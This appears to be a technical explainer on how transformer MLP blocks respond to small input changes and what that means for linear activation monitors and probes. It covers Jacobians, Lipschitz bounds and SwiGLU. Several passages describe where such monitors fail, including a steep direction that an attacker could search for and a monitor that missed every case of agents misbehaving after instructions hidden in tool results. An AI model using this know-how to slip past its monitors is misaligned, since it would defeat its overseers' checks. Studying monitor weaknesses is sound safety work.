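# Sensitivity of transformer MLP layers to small input changes, and what it means for monitoring models by linear features

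## MLP blocks, linear features and activation monitors

A large language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, then transforms that list layer by layer to predict the next token. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. An activation monitor is a small detector that runs on these activations while the model works and flags those that match a pattern its operator wants to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The simplest monitors reduce an activation to one number and compare it with a threshold. How well that number predicts the model's behavior depends largely on the computation that follows the monitored activation. Much of that computation happens in MLP blocks, where a small change may barely affect the output at one input, while a change of the same size affects it greatly at another.

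A monitor can be simple to build, as a worked example in *Undercurrent* (2026) shows. The paper describes software for running monitors inside a live model. Its developers used 2,000 online comments to train a detector of toxic language on the activations of GPT-2, a small, old model. Each training run took about four minutes on a laptop. The detector gave the prompt "Thanks for sharing, the recipe looks great." a score of 0.025, and the software let GPT-2 continue. An insult scored 0.991, above the threshold of 0.5, and the software stopped GPT-2 after one token. Running such a detector takes very little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to prefer detectors trained on activations, called probes, to a second language model that checks every conversation.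 Google DeepMind now uses probes to guard against misuse of its Gemini models.

### The residual stream and the MLP block

Most language models today are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these blocks as attached to a residual stream. The stream is a vector kept for each token, and every block adds its output to it. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

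Modern MLP blocks begin by normalising their input. LayerNorm, the common version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that this puts every vector on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of dimensions. A learned scale and shift follow. RMSNorm, which Meta's Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both methods remove the length of the stream vector x, so doubling every entry of x leaves the normalised vector unchanged.

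Write n(x) for the normalised vector. The block then computes

MLP(x) = W₂ g(W₁ n(x) + b₁) + b₂

and adds the result to x. W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ learned constants (which many recent models drop), and g is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The entries that come out of g are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron has an input vector, a row of W₁, and an output vector, a column of W₂. The inner product of n(x) with the input vector measures how well the two match, g converts the match into a strength, and the block adds that much of the output vector to the stream.

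Most models use one of a few choices of g. The oldest is the rectified linear unit,

ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

which is flat below zero and passes its input unchanged above. The Gaussian error linear unit,

GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

rounds off the corner: GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) about −0.16, and far from zero it is almost the same as ReLU. SwiGLU, one of several designs from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, alters the block itself. It takes two linear maps of the input, passes one through Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and multiplies the results entry by entry (⊙):

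MLP(x) = W₂ [Swish(W₁ n(x)) ⊙ V n(x)].

The extra matrix V adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The SwiGLU model still predicted held-out text better than the ReLU one, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 (lower is better). Shazeer offers no explanation for the improvement. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). The multiplication makes a neuron's response steeper than either factor alone. For example, if both of its inputs go from 1 to 2, its value goes from 0.73 to 3.52.

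Without g and the normalisation, the block would compute W₂W₁x plus a constant, and the stream after it would be (I + W₂W₁)x plus a constant, where I is the identity matrix. Each further block of this kind would multiply by another fixed matrix and add another constant, so any number of them would combine into one linear map plus a constant vector, y = Mx + c.

Monitoring would be easy in such a network. Any output score that is an inner product u·y, such as the score for a candidate next token, would equal (Mᵀu)·x + u·c, so a monitor on the first activation with direction Mᵀu would compute the final score exactly. The gain in a given direction (the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change) would also be the same at every input. With g in place, no single M describes the network at every input.

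A vector v added early to the residual stream does not simply turn up later as an extra v, though people sometimes conclude that it will because a late activation is the exact sum of what the blocks have added. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the architecture, explains that every later block recomputes its own contribution from the altered stream, through its normalisation and its nonlinearity. The note says that adding vectors often does steer models in the intended way, but that this is an experimental finding which the architecture does not guarantee, which seems a fair point.

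### Concepts as directions

The idea that an inner product could measure a concept goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state the general form. An activation is a weighted sum,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the text and aᵢ is its feature direction. Only the step from strengths to activation is linear here. How strongly a sentence expresses sarcasm, say, may depend on its words in as complicated a way as one likes.

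The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store features as directions, has strong and weak versions. The strong version covers every feature, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to it, such as several models that arrange the days of the week on a circle. The weak version covers only some features. It has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Results also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes were 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim that a feature is linear to name the model, layer,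 concept and dataset. Claims about monitors should do the same, because a direction's success at one layer on one dataset is weak evidence that it will work at other layers or on other datasets.

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. A language model presumably needs to represent far more than d concepts. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny ReLU networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

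The price is interference, the unwanted contribution one feature makes to the reading of another because their directions overlap. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have an inner product of about 0.31, so a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to its neighbour's reading. In general, a reading along a vector w comes out as

w·x = z₁(w·a₁) + z₂(w·a₂) + … + zₘ(w·aₘ),

and every term but the intended one is interference. Small overlaps add up: twenty active features that each overlap with w by 0.05 contribute as much as the target concept at full strength.

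The formula also shows that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction that stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the same distinction. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A cat monitor that uses the storage direction (1, 0) gives 1 for a unit of cat, but also 0.6 for a unit of happy. A monitor that uses (1, −0.75) still gives 1 for cat and gives 0 for happy.

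With many features, no choice of vectors removes all the interference. Garg and colleagues show that if up to k features are active at once, reading them all by inner products takes a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k². A nonlinear decoder needs only about k dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor. Adding a constant to each inner product and applying an activation function barely reduces the number of dimensions that inner products need.

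Nobody hands researchers a list of feature directions, so they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find candidates. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions:

f(x) = h(Ex + e), x̂ = Df(x) + c.

The encoder matrix E and the nonlinearity h produce the list f(x), which is much longer than x and mostly zeros. The columns of D are the dictionary. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number or size of the nonzero entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early use of the method on small models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million dictionary entries in total. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did similar work for Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable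 Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned entries latents and keep "feature" for the concepts the model is supposed to hold, which may not match the latents.

### The linear monitor

A linear monitor takes the inner product of an activation with a fixed direction and raises a flag when the result passes a threshold τ:

s(x) = w·x + b, flag if s(x) > τ.

The toxicity detector on GPT-2 has this form. It is a logistic regression, so it maps s(x) to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This function is increasing and equals 0.5 at s = 0, so the score is above 0.5 exactly when s(x) is above 0. The insult's score of 0.991 corresponds to s = 4.7, and the recipe's 0.025 to s = −3.7. Other methods compute w without regression. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs that a model's attempt at a problem will pass, sets w to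 the mean activation of successful attempts minus that of failed ones.

An SAE latent is also a linear monitor, with the matching row of E as its w. In the JumpReLU design used by Gemma Scope, latent i is active exactly when its entry of Ex + e exceeds a learned threshold θᵢ. TopK SAEs are an exception because they keep only the K largest entries, so whether one latent is active also depends on all the others.

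Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. A monitor that uses it is therefore a linear monitor on activations rescaled to length one or, equivalently, a monitor on the raw activation with a threshold proportional to the activation's length. The MLP block also discards this length, which gives some reason to prefer cosine similarity.

A text yields one activation per token, and monitors differ in how they combine them. The linear probes that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline average the token scores, which is equivalent to scoring the average activation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, score every token and flag a conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. Their detector applies a nonlinear map before scoring and keeps a memory of earlier tokens. Without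 these and the input normalisation, it reduces to a linear probe.

### Presence, use and behaviour

What a monitor detects depends on its training labels. GPT-2's toxicity detector was trained on ratings of the comments themselves, so its success on held-out comments shows that a concept is present in the activation but not what GPT-2 would have written next.

A model may carry information about a concept that its later layers don't use, and Lee and colleagues stress that a probe alone cannot rule this out. The usual test is to change the activation along the concept's direction and see whether the output changes to match. Researchers at Anthropic did this with an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge.

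Predicting what the model will do is harder still. The model may refuse a harmful request, so Alfano and colleagues label requests and replies separately. They want the score to rise at the request and fall once the model declines. Gao (2026) recommends in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that developers decide on the target before any test, and treats a property of the input and a future action as different targets. Gao also observes that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed. They cannot contain information about its behaviour that the text lacks, though extracting that information from them may take much less computation. The case against inner products mainly concerns their use in predicting behaviour.

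The experiments repeatedly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The toxicity detectors scored between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the layer. AUROC involves no threshold, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a given threshold. In a test on agents facing malicious instructions hidden in tool results, one of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved.

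KL divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p. For next-token predictions, it is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Experimenters use it to measure how much a nudge to an activation changes a model's predictions. If the nudge changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 90/10 to 50/50, the KL divergence is about 0.37, with the original distribution as p.

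## Sensitivity and nonlinearity as two separate properties

In a linear network y = Mx + c, a monitor on the first activation x can compute any output score exactly, however large the gain. Suppose the score is 1,000x₁ − 500, where x₁ is the first entry of x. Raising x₁ from 0.499 to 0.501 takes the score from −1 to 1, so the network is very sensitive to x₁. A monitor that flags an input when x₁ is above 0.5 still flags exactly the inputs with a positive score. The same threshold would work if the score were x₁ − 0.5, which has a gain of only 1.

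The absolute value function, by contrast, is nonlinear, but its output never changes by more than its input does. Two ReLU neurons can compute it, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). No single threshold on t separates the inputs where |t| > 1 from the rest, because |t| exceeds 1 at t = −2 and t = 2 but not at t = 0.

Sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. A network is nonlinear if no single linear map describes that change at every input. A monitor that uses a fixed direction can work on a linear network of any sensitivity, but it can fail on a nonlinear network even when sensitivity is very low.

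### Gain and the Jacobian

Gain compares the outputs at two inputs, x and x + δ:

gain = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The result depends on the starting point, the direction and the size of the step, so a gain quoted without them means little. It also leaves out the direction of the output change, which may be one that later layers ignore. And it compares absolute lengths, although a change of length 1 is large for an activation of length 2 and tiny for one of length 500.

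The Jacobian J(x) covers all very small steps from one input. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j, and for a small δ

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

The gain of a very small step from x in a unit direction u is ‖J(x)u‖, where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. For a linear map y = Ax, the Jacobian is A at every input, so the first-order approximation is exact for steps of any size. For a nonlinear function, the approximation is reliable only near x.

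For a linear map y = Ax, an output reading v·y is the inner product of x with one fixed vector, Aᵀv. In a nonlinear block with Jacobian J(x), a small step δ changes the reading by about (J(x)ᵀv)·δ. The relevant direction, J(x)ᵀv, changes with x, but a linear monitor uses the same weight vector w for every x. For y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and v = 1, the direction is (1, 1) where both entries of x are positive, (1, 0) or (0, 1) where only one is, and (0, 0) where neither is.

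### The Jacobian of an MLP block

To find the Jacobian of an MLP block, follow a small change through it. Let z = n(x) be the normalised input. A change δ in z changes the inputs of the neurons by W₁δ. Each neuron multiplies its part of that change by the slope of g at its own input, and W₂ maps the results to the output. For a ReLU or GELU block, therefore,

J(z) = W₂ diag(g′(W₁z + b₁)) W₁,

where diag(·) is the matrix with the given entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weights are the same for every input, so the Jacobian varies only through the slopes. ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, and the Jacobian stays constant until some neuron switches on or off, when it jumps. GELU's slope changes gradually and peaks at about 1.13, according to Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

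A SwiGLU block multiplies two quantities that both depend on z, so the product rule gives two terms. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, derive a Jacobian that reads, in the notation used here,

J(z) = W₂ [diag(s) V + diag(d) W₁],

with s = Swish(W₁z) and d = (Vz) ⊙ Swish′(W₁z).

The Swish factor is the neuron's gate, and the matching entry of Vz is the value it gates. The term with s describes how the output changes when only the value changes, and the term with d describes how it changes when only the gate changes. If a neuron has a large value, a small change in its gate produces a large change in its output.

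These formulas treat z as the input. The Jacobian of the block's output with respect to the residual stream x is J(z) multiplied on the right by the Jacobian of the normalisation. The stream after the block still contains x, so its Jacobian also includes the identity matrix. Adding the identity can raise or lower the gain. For example, if a change δ in x changes the block's output by −0.8δ, the stream after the block changes by only 0.2δ. Gains measured in different papers are comparable only if they use the same choice of input and output.

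### A steep step from two neurons

Two ReLU neurons are enough to make a function that is flat almost everywhere and very steep in one narrow place:

f(t) = 20[ReLU(t − 0.5) − ReLU(t − 0.55)].

Below t = 0.5, both neurons are off and f is 0. Between 0.5 and 0.55, one neuron is on and f rises with a slope of 20. Above 0.55, both are on, their slopes cancel, and f stays at 1. If t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average gain is 1, even though the gain is 0 at 95% of inputs and 20 at the other 5%.

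No function of the form wt + c equals f(t) across the step, but a threshold at t = 0.525 still identifies every input where f exceeds 0.5, because f never decreases. So steepness and nonlinearity together don't necessarily rule out a linear monitor that only has to give a yes or no. To rule one out, the output must depend on the input in such a way that no single direction orders the inputs by their outputs, as with |t|.

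### Spectral norm and root-mean-square gain

A Jacobian gives a different gain in each direction, and researchers usually reduce these to one or two numbers. The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest of them. The root-mean-square gain is

‖J‖_F / √d,

where d is the input dimension and the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It describes random directions. For a random unit vector u that favours no direction, the average of uuᵀ is I/d, so the average of ‖Ju‖² is ‖J‖_F²/d. The square root puts the result back on the scale of a gain.

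Suppose a Jacobian on 100 dimensions has a gain of 20 in one direction and 0.5 in the 99 directions perpendicular to it. Its spectral norm is 20, and its squared Frobenius norm is 20² + 99 × 0.5² = 424.75, so its root-mean-square gain is √4.2475, or about 2.06. You can't tell from the spectral norm alone that the map shrinks vectors in the other 99 directions, or from the root-mean-square gain alone that one direction is so steep. The median gain over random directions is only about 1.4, and fewer than one random direction in a million has a gain above 10. Random noise would therefore almost never expose the steep direction, but a feature direction might happen to lie along it, and an attacker could search for it.

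The two measures are related through the stable rank, ‖J‖_F²/‖J‖₂², which is roughly the number of directions with a gain close to the largest. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tracks the stable rank of weight matrices during training. The root-mean-square gain equals the spectral norm times √(stable rank/d). In the example the stable rank is only 1.06, which is why the two measures differ by almost a factor of ten.

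Some papers report ‖J‖_F²/d without taking the square root. Jaca and colleagues say it gives the "average stretching factor" for a random perturbation, but it is a mean *squared* gain. In the example it is 4.25, about twice the root-mean-square gain and three times the median. For a map that halves every vector, it is 0.25, not 0.5. A value above 1 still means that the root-mean-square gain is above 1, so findings that a layer expands perturbations in this sense remain valid, but the square root is needed to find how much the layer expands them.

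Jaca and colleagues also give a cheap estimate of this quantity that avoids computing the Jacobian. For an ordinary MLP with m neurons,

‖J‖_F² ≈ γ ‖W₁‖_F² ‖W₂‖_F² / m,

where γ is the mean squared slope of the neurons. The estimate assumes that the neurons' weight vectors have similar lengths and that the cross terms between different neurons cancel. With ReLU, γ is simply the fraction of neurons that are on, so quadrupling this fraction would roughly double the root-mean-square gain. The SwiGLU version uses the mean squares of s and d. It followed the exact values closely in most layers of the small reasoning model they studied. The main discrepancy was in the second and third layers, where a few outlying tokens inflated the measured average, a danger with any mean of squares.

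A monitor's operator may care more about one feature's effect on one reading than about all directions. If u is a feature direction at the input and v is a reading direction at the output, v·J(x)u is the change in the reading per unit of the feature, for small changes. Unlike a gain, it can be negative. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a method that trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and penalises the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents so that few of them are large. Both are TopK SAEs, so at most K² derivatives are nonzero for each token. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) extended the formula for these derivatives to include normalisation and the residual connection. To keep the formula manageable, it replaced LayerNorm, in which every output entry depends on every input entry, with a function that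 acts on each entry separately.

### Lipschitz constants

A Jacobian describes one input, while a Lipschitz constant L covers a whole region:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region.

If f is differentiable on a convex region, the smallest possible L is the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over that region. The two-neuron step has L = 20 between 0 and 1, even though its gain is zero at 95% of inputs there. A small L guarantees that no small change has a large effect anywhere in the region, but a large L doesn't show how common the steep places are or whether the network's inputs ever fall there.

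The smallest L is hard to compute for a large network, so researchers usually multiply the constants of its parts. Luo and colleagues list the ingredients. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and the constant of an activation function is its steepest slope: 1 for ReLU, about 1.13 for GELU and about 1.1 for Swish. A ReLU or GELU block, as a function of z, therefore has

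L ≤ ‖W₂‖₂ L_g ‖W₁‖₂,

where L_g is the activation's constant. A residual connection adds 1. (In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), the networks use GELU divided by 1.1289, which brings its constant down to 1.)

Such products can be very loose bounds. For the two-neuron step, W₁ is a column of two ones, with spectral norm √2, and W₂ is the row (20, −20), with spectral norm 20√2. The bound is 40, twice the true constant, because it ignores the cancellation between the neurons. The bound gets much looser with depth. If each of 24 blocks has L = 1 before the residual connection, the bound for the whole stack is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The actual gain reaches the product of the layers' spectral norms only if each layer's most amplified output points in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Ren and colleagues measured this alignment between neighbouring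 layers in a small transformer and saw it rise before training collapsed.

A bound can also be too low if it leaves something out. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix preserves lengths and there is no nonlinear activation. The growth comes from batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its size across a batch of inputs and can itself have a high gain. This construction wouldn't work in language models, because they normalise each token separately. Once the tokens are normalised, length-preserving matrices leave the distances between them unchanged. But a bound on a transformer's sensitivity that uses only its weight matrices still leaves out the effect of normalisation.

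### Why SwiGLU needs normalised inputs

SwiGLU has no Lipschitz constant that holds for inputs of every norm. If a neuron's gate input and value both equal t, its output is t·Swish(t), which is close to t² for large t. The slope is then close to 2t, about 20 at t = 10 and 200 at t = 100, so it grows without bound.

Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, uses the product rule to show that the growth is at most proportional to the input's length:

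‖J(z)‖₂ ≤ C‖z‖, with C = ‖W₂‖₂ (1.1 ‖V‖ᵣ ‖W₁‖₂ + ‖W₁‖ᵣ ‖V‖₂).

Here ‖·‖ᵣ is the length of a matrix's longest row. We bound the two diagonal matrices in the SwiGLU Jacobian by bounding their entries, since the spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value. No entry of Vz exceeds ‖V‖ᵣ‖z‖ in absolute value, and the slope of Swish is at most about 1.1, which gives the term from d. Since |Swish(t)| ≤ |t|, no entry of s exceeds ‖W₁‖ᵣ‖z‖ in absolute value, which gives the term from s.

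RMSNorm without a learned scale puts z on the sphere of radius √d, where the bound becomes the constant C√d. The straight line between two points on the sphere runs through its interior, where ‖z‖ is smaller, so C√d is also a Lipschitz constant for the block on the sphere. A learned scale of limited size stretches the sphere but leaves it bounded. More generally, as *Hista and Numca* (2026) notes, the norm of SwiGLU's Jacobian is unbounded over the whole space but bounded on any compact (closed and bounded) set.

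Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, describe the same pattern with an exponent σ, defined so that over inputs of length up to R, the Jacobian's norm grows no faster than R to the power σ. The exponent is 0 for an MLP with ReLU or GELU and 1 for a gated block without normalisation, and normalising the gated block's input brings it back to 0. They also trained a small time-series forecasting model with and without the normalisation, and every version that left the gated block unnormalised diverged in all five runs. Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the block's output, which grows as the square of its input, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the Jacobian.

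Normalisation divides by the size of x, so its Jacobian grows without limit as x approaches zero. Implementations prevent this by adding a small constant ε inside the square root in the denominator. Pethick notes that RMSNorm with scale c then has the Lipschitz constant c/√ε. For c = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 1,000. The gain reaches this value only at the zero vector, so the constant is a loose upper bound on the gain at ordinary activations.

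### Linearisation error

Linearisation error measures how far the Jacobian's prediction misses for a step of a given size:

error = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − J(x)δ‖.

Dividing by the length of the true change gives a relative error. In a smooth function, halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter. In a ReLU block with z as its input, the error is exactly zero until the step is long enough to switch a neuron on or off. The two-neuron step shows how the prediction can fail in both directions:

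| Step in t | Predicted change from 0.48 | True change from 0.48 | Predicted change from 0.52 | True change from 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |

The Jacobian is zero at 0.48, even though the output changes sharply just beyond that point. It is 20 at 0.52, where extrapolating from it greatly overestimates the effect of a large input change.

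A small error shows only that the Jacobian at x is accurate near x. For steps of 0.01, the error in the table is zero at both starting points, but the slopes there are 0 and 20. Local accuracy is not enough for a linear monitor, because it applies the same w to every input. A more relevant test computes J(x)ᵀv at many inputs and checks, for instance by cosine similarity, whether the vectors point in the same direction. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports data that could be used for such a test, with 1,000 Jacobians for each layer of several models, one per text sample, and their mean. If a layer were linear, all 1,000 would be identical.

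### How to measure sensitivity

The simplest method, finite differences, is to run the block at x and at x + hu, where u is a unit vector and h is a small number, and divide the difference between the outputs by h. This needs no derivatives, but curvature distorts the result if h is too large, and rounding error dominates if h is too small. Many models run in 16-bit arithmetic, and in the common FP16 format neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.0001 to 0.75 changes nothing. When Jaca and colleagues shrank their perturbations far enough, the measured response levelled off at about the size of this spacing.

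Automatic differentiation, which every major machine-learning library provides, removes the need to choose h. A Jacobian-vector product returns J(x)u for a chosen u. A vector-Jacobian product returns J(x)ᵀv, the input direction to which a reading v responds. Each takes about as much compute as a few runs of the block, and neither requires computing the whole matrix.

Computing the full Jacobian takes one product per dimension, or 4,096 for the Llama and OLMo models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. The researchers computed these matrices in 32-bit arithmetic and passed each activation through the layer as if it were a one-token text. With only one token, the attention weight is always 1, so their Jacobians leave out any changes in attention weights between tokens.

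Power iteration finds the spectral norm without the full matrix. It starts with a random unit vector u, computes Ju, multiplies the result by Jᵀ, rescales to length one and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along each singular direction of J by the square of the gain in that direction, so the steepest direction comes to dominate. In the 100-dimensional example, one round boosts the steep direction by a factor of 1,600 relative to the others, and ‖Ju‖ is then almost exactly 20. When the two largest gains are close, the direction converges slowly, but this barely affects the estimate of the norm. Apart from rounding error, the estimate never exceeds the true spectral norm, so stopping early underestimates it.

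Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds for attention blocks, multiplying by both J and Jᵀ. *No Free Swap* (2026) used 20 rounds with finite differences and a step of 10⁻³, on ten prompts for each layer of GPT-2 Medium. Ten prompts can establish a typical value but could easily miss rare inputs with a much higher one. Finite differences give only Ju, so multiplying by Jᵀ requires another method. Repeated multiplication by J alone tends towards J's largest eigenvalue, which can be far below the spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 20) and (0, 0) has a spectral norm of 20, but its only eigenvalue is zero.

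Averaging ‖Ju‖² over random unit vectors u and taking the square root gives an estimate of the root-mean-square gain. Multiplying the average by d before taking the root gives an estimate of the Frobenius norm. The number of draws matters most when a few directions have much larger gains than the rest. In the 100-dimensional example, the true mean square is 4.25. The standard error of its estimate is about 1.8 with ten draws and about 0.18 with 1,000.

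Finally, the linearisation error needs checking at several step sizes, from just above the size where rounding error dominates up to changes that matter in practice, such as the difference between two prompts. In a related check, Jaca and colleagues varied the size r of a perturbation at the start of the model and found that its size in the middle layers grew almost proportionally, as r to the power 0.993. This is consistent with a linear response over the range they tested, but it concerns only the length of the change. A full check also compares the direction of the true change with that of J(x)δ, because two changes of the same length can have opposite effects on the reading of a linear feature.

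## How an MLP block turns a small input change into a large output change

### Neurons that switch on or off

The output of an MLP block is a sum over neurons, so its Jacobian is too. Let p be a ReLU neuron's input weight vector and o its output weight vector. The neuron contributes the matrix opᵀ to the Jacobian while it is on and nothing while it is off. A step across the neuron's threshold, however short, adds or removes this matrix, which changes the gain in any direction by at most ‖o‖‖p‖. Because the neuron's value is zero at the threshold, the output is continuous there and only its rate of change jumps.

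Switching one neuron with ordinary weights changes the output little, but a small input change can switch many neurons at once. Suppose the inputs to 16,384 neurons follow a standard normal distribution. Raising every input by 0.05 switches on about 2% of the neurons, or roughly 330. If their output vectors point in unrelated directions, their combined effect is about 18 times that of one neuron (the square root of 330). A large output change requires either many neurons with similar output vectors or a few with large weights.

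The two-neuron step has large output weights, 20 and −20. In general, a rise of height H over a width Δ needs a weight of H/Δ to start it and −H/Δ to stop it. The opposite signs limit the total change to H, so the pair can be very steep without producing a large output. Halving the width doubles both weights, and this is discouraged by weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

GELU needs large input weights as well to produce a steep rise, because its slope changes gradually. Replacing ReLU with GELU and keeping the same weights spreads the rise over a few units of t and lowers its steepest slope from 20 to about 0.8. Multiplying the input weights and biases by 100 and dividing the output weights by 100 raises the steepest slope to about 23.

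### Small shifts that add up

A neuron's input is an inner product, so tiny shifts in many coordinates can add up. For example, a neuron's input weight vector of length 1 could weight 4,096 coordinates equally, at 1/64 each. Shifting every coordinate by 0.00078 would then move the inner product by 4,096 × 0.00078 / 64, or about 0.05. A typical coordinate has a size of about 1 after normalisation, so each shift is less than a thousandth of that size. If the inner product starts at 0.5 and feeds the two-neuron step, the output goes from 0 to 1.

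The shifts have to match the signs of the weights. Shifts of the same size with random signs typically move the inner product by only 0.00078, 64 times less.

Summation has a gain of only 1, though, because the vector of shifts has length 64 × 0.00078 = 0.05, the same as the change in the inner product. The factor of 20 comes from the output weights. A linear monitor also computes an inner product, which would change by 0.05 too if the monitor had the same direction as the neuron's input vector. Summation alone is therefore no reason to expect a monitor and a model to disagree.

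### Neurons that multiply

A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, p for the gate and q for the value, and computes Swish(p·z)(q·z) from the normalised input z. Its derivative with respect to p·z is proportional to q·z. If p·z rises from 3 to 3.05, the neuron's output rises by about 0.54 when q·z is 10, but by only 0.005 when q·z is 0.1. A large value of q·z can therefore make the output sensitive to small changes in the gate input, even if no neuron crosses a threshold.

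In many trained models, a few tokens have values in a few coordinates of the residual stream that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace these massive activations mainly to multiplication in SwiGLU blocks. Their explanation starts from the fact that Swish(t) is close to t when t is large and positive. Where this holds for the neurons that matter, output coordinate k is approximately

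yₖ ≈ Σᵢ oᵢₖ (pᵢ·z)(qᵢ·z) = zᵀUₖz, with Uₖ = Σᵢ oᵢₖ pᵢqᵢᵀ,

where oᵢₖ is entry k of neuron i's output vector. This is a quadratic form, so doubling z would quadruple the output. Since zᵀUₖz equals zᵀUₖᵀz, we can replace Uₖ with the symmetric matrix Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2, which has perpendicular unit eigenvectors r₁, r₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …:

yₖ ≈ λ₁(r₁·z)² + λ₂(r₂·z)² + …

Suppose one eigenvalue λ, with eigenvector r, is much larger than the others. RMSNorm gives z the length √d (its learned scale can go into the weights), so r·z = √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between r and z. Then

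yₖ ≈ λ(r·z)² = λ d cos²θ.

The last line of the paper's derivation has λ√d cos θ instead, which appears to drop the square. At d = 4,096, raising the cosine from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the output, from 41λ to 164λ, whereas without the square it would only double.

Normalisation keeps z on a sphere, so a change in x can alter only the direction of z. By the same formula, moving z a short distance along the sphere towards r changes yₖ at the rate λ√d sin 2θ, where θ is the angle between z and r. At d = 4,096, this rate is zero when z is perpendicular to r, 13λ when cos θ is 0.1, and 25λ when cos θ is 0.2. It peaks at 64λ when θ is 45 degrees and falls to zero when z points along r.

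### The evidence from Llama 2 7B

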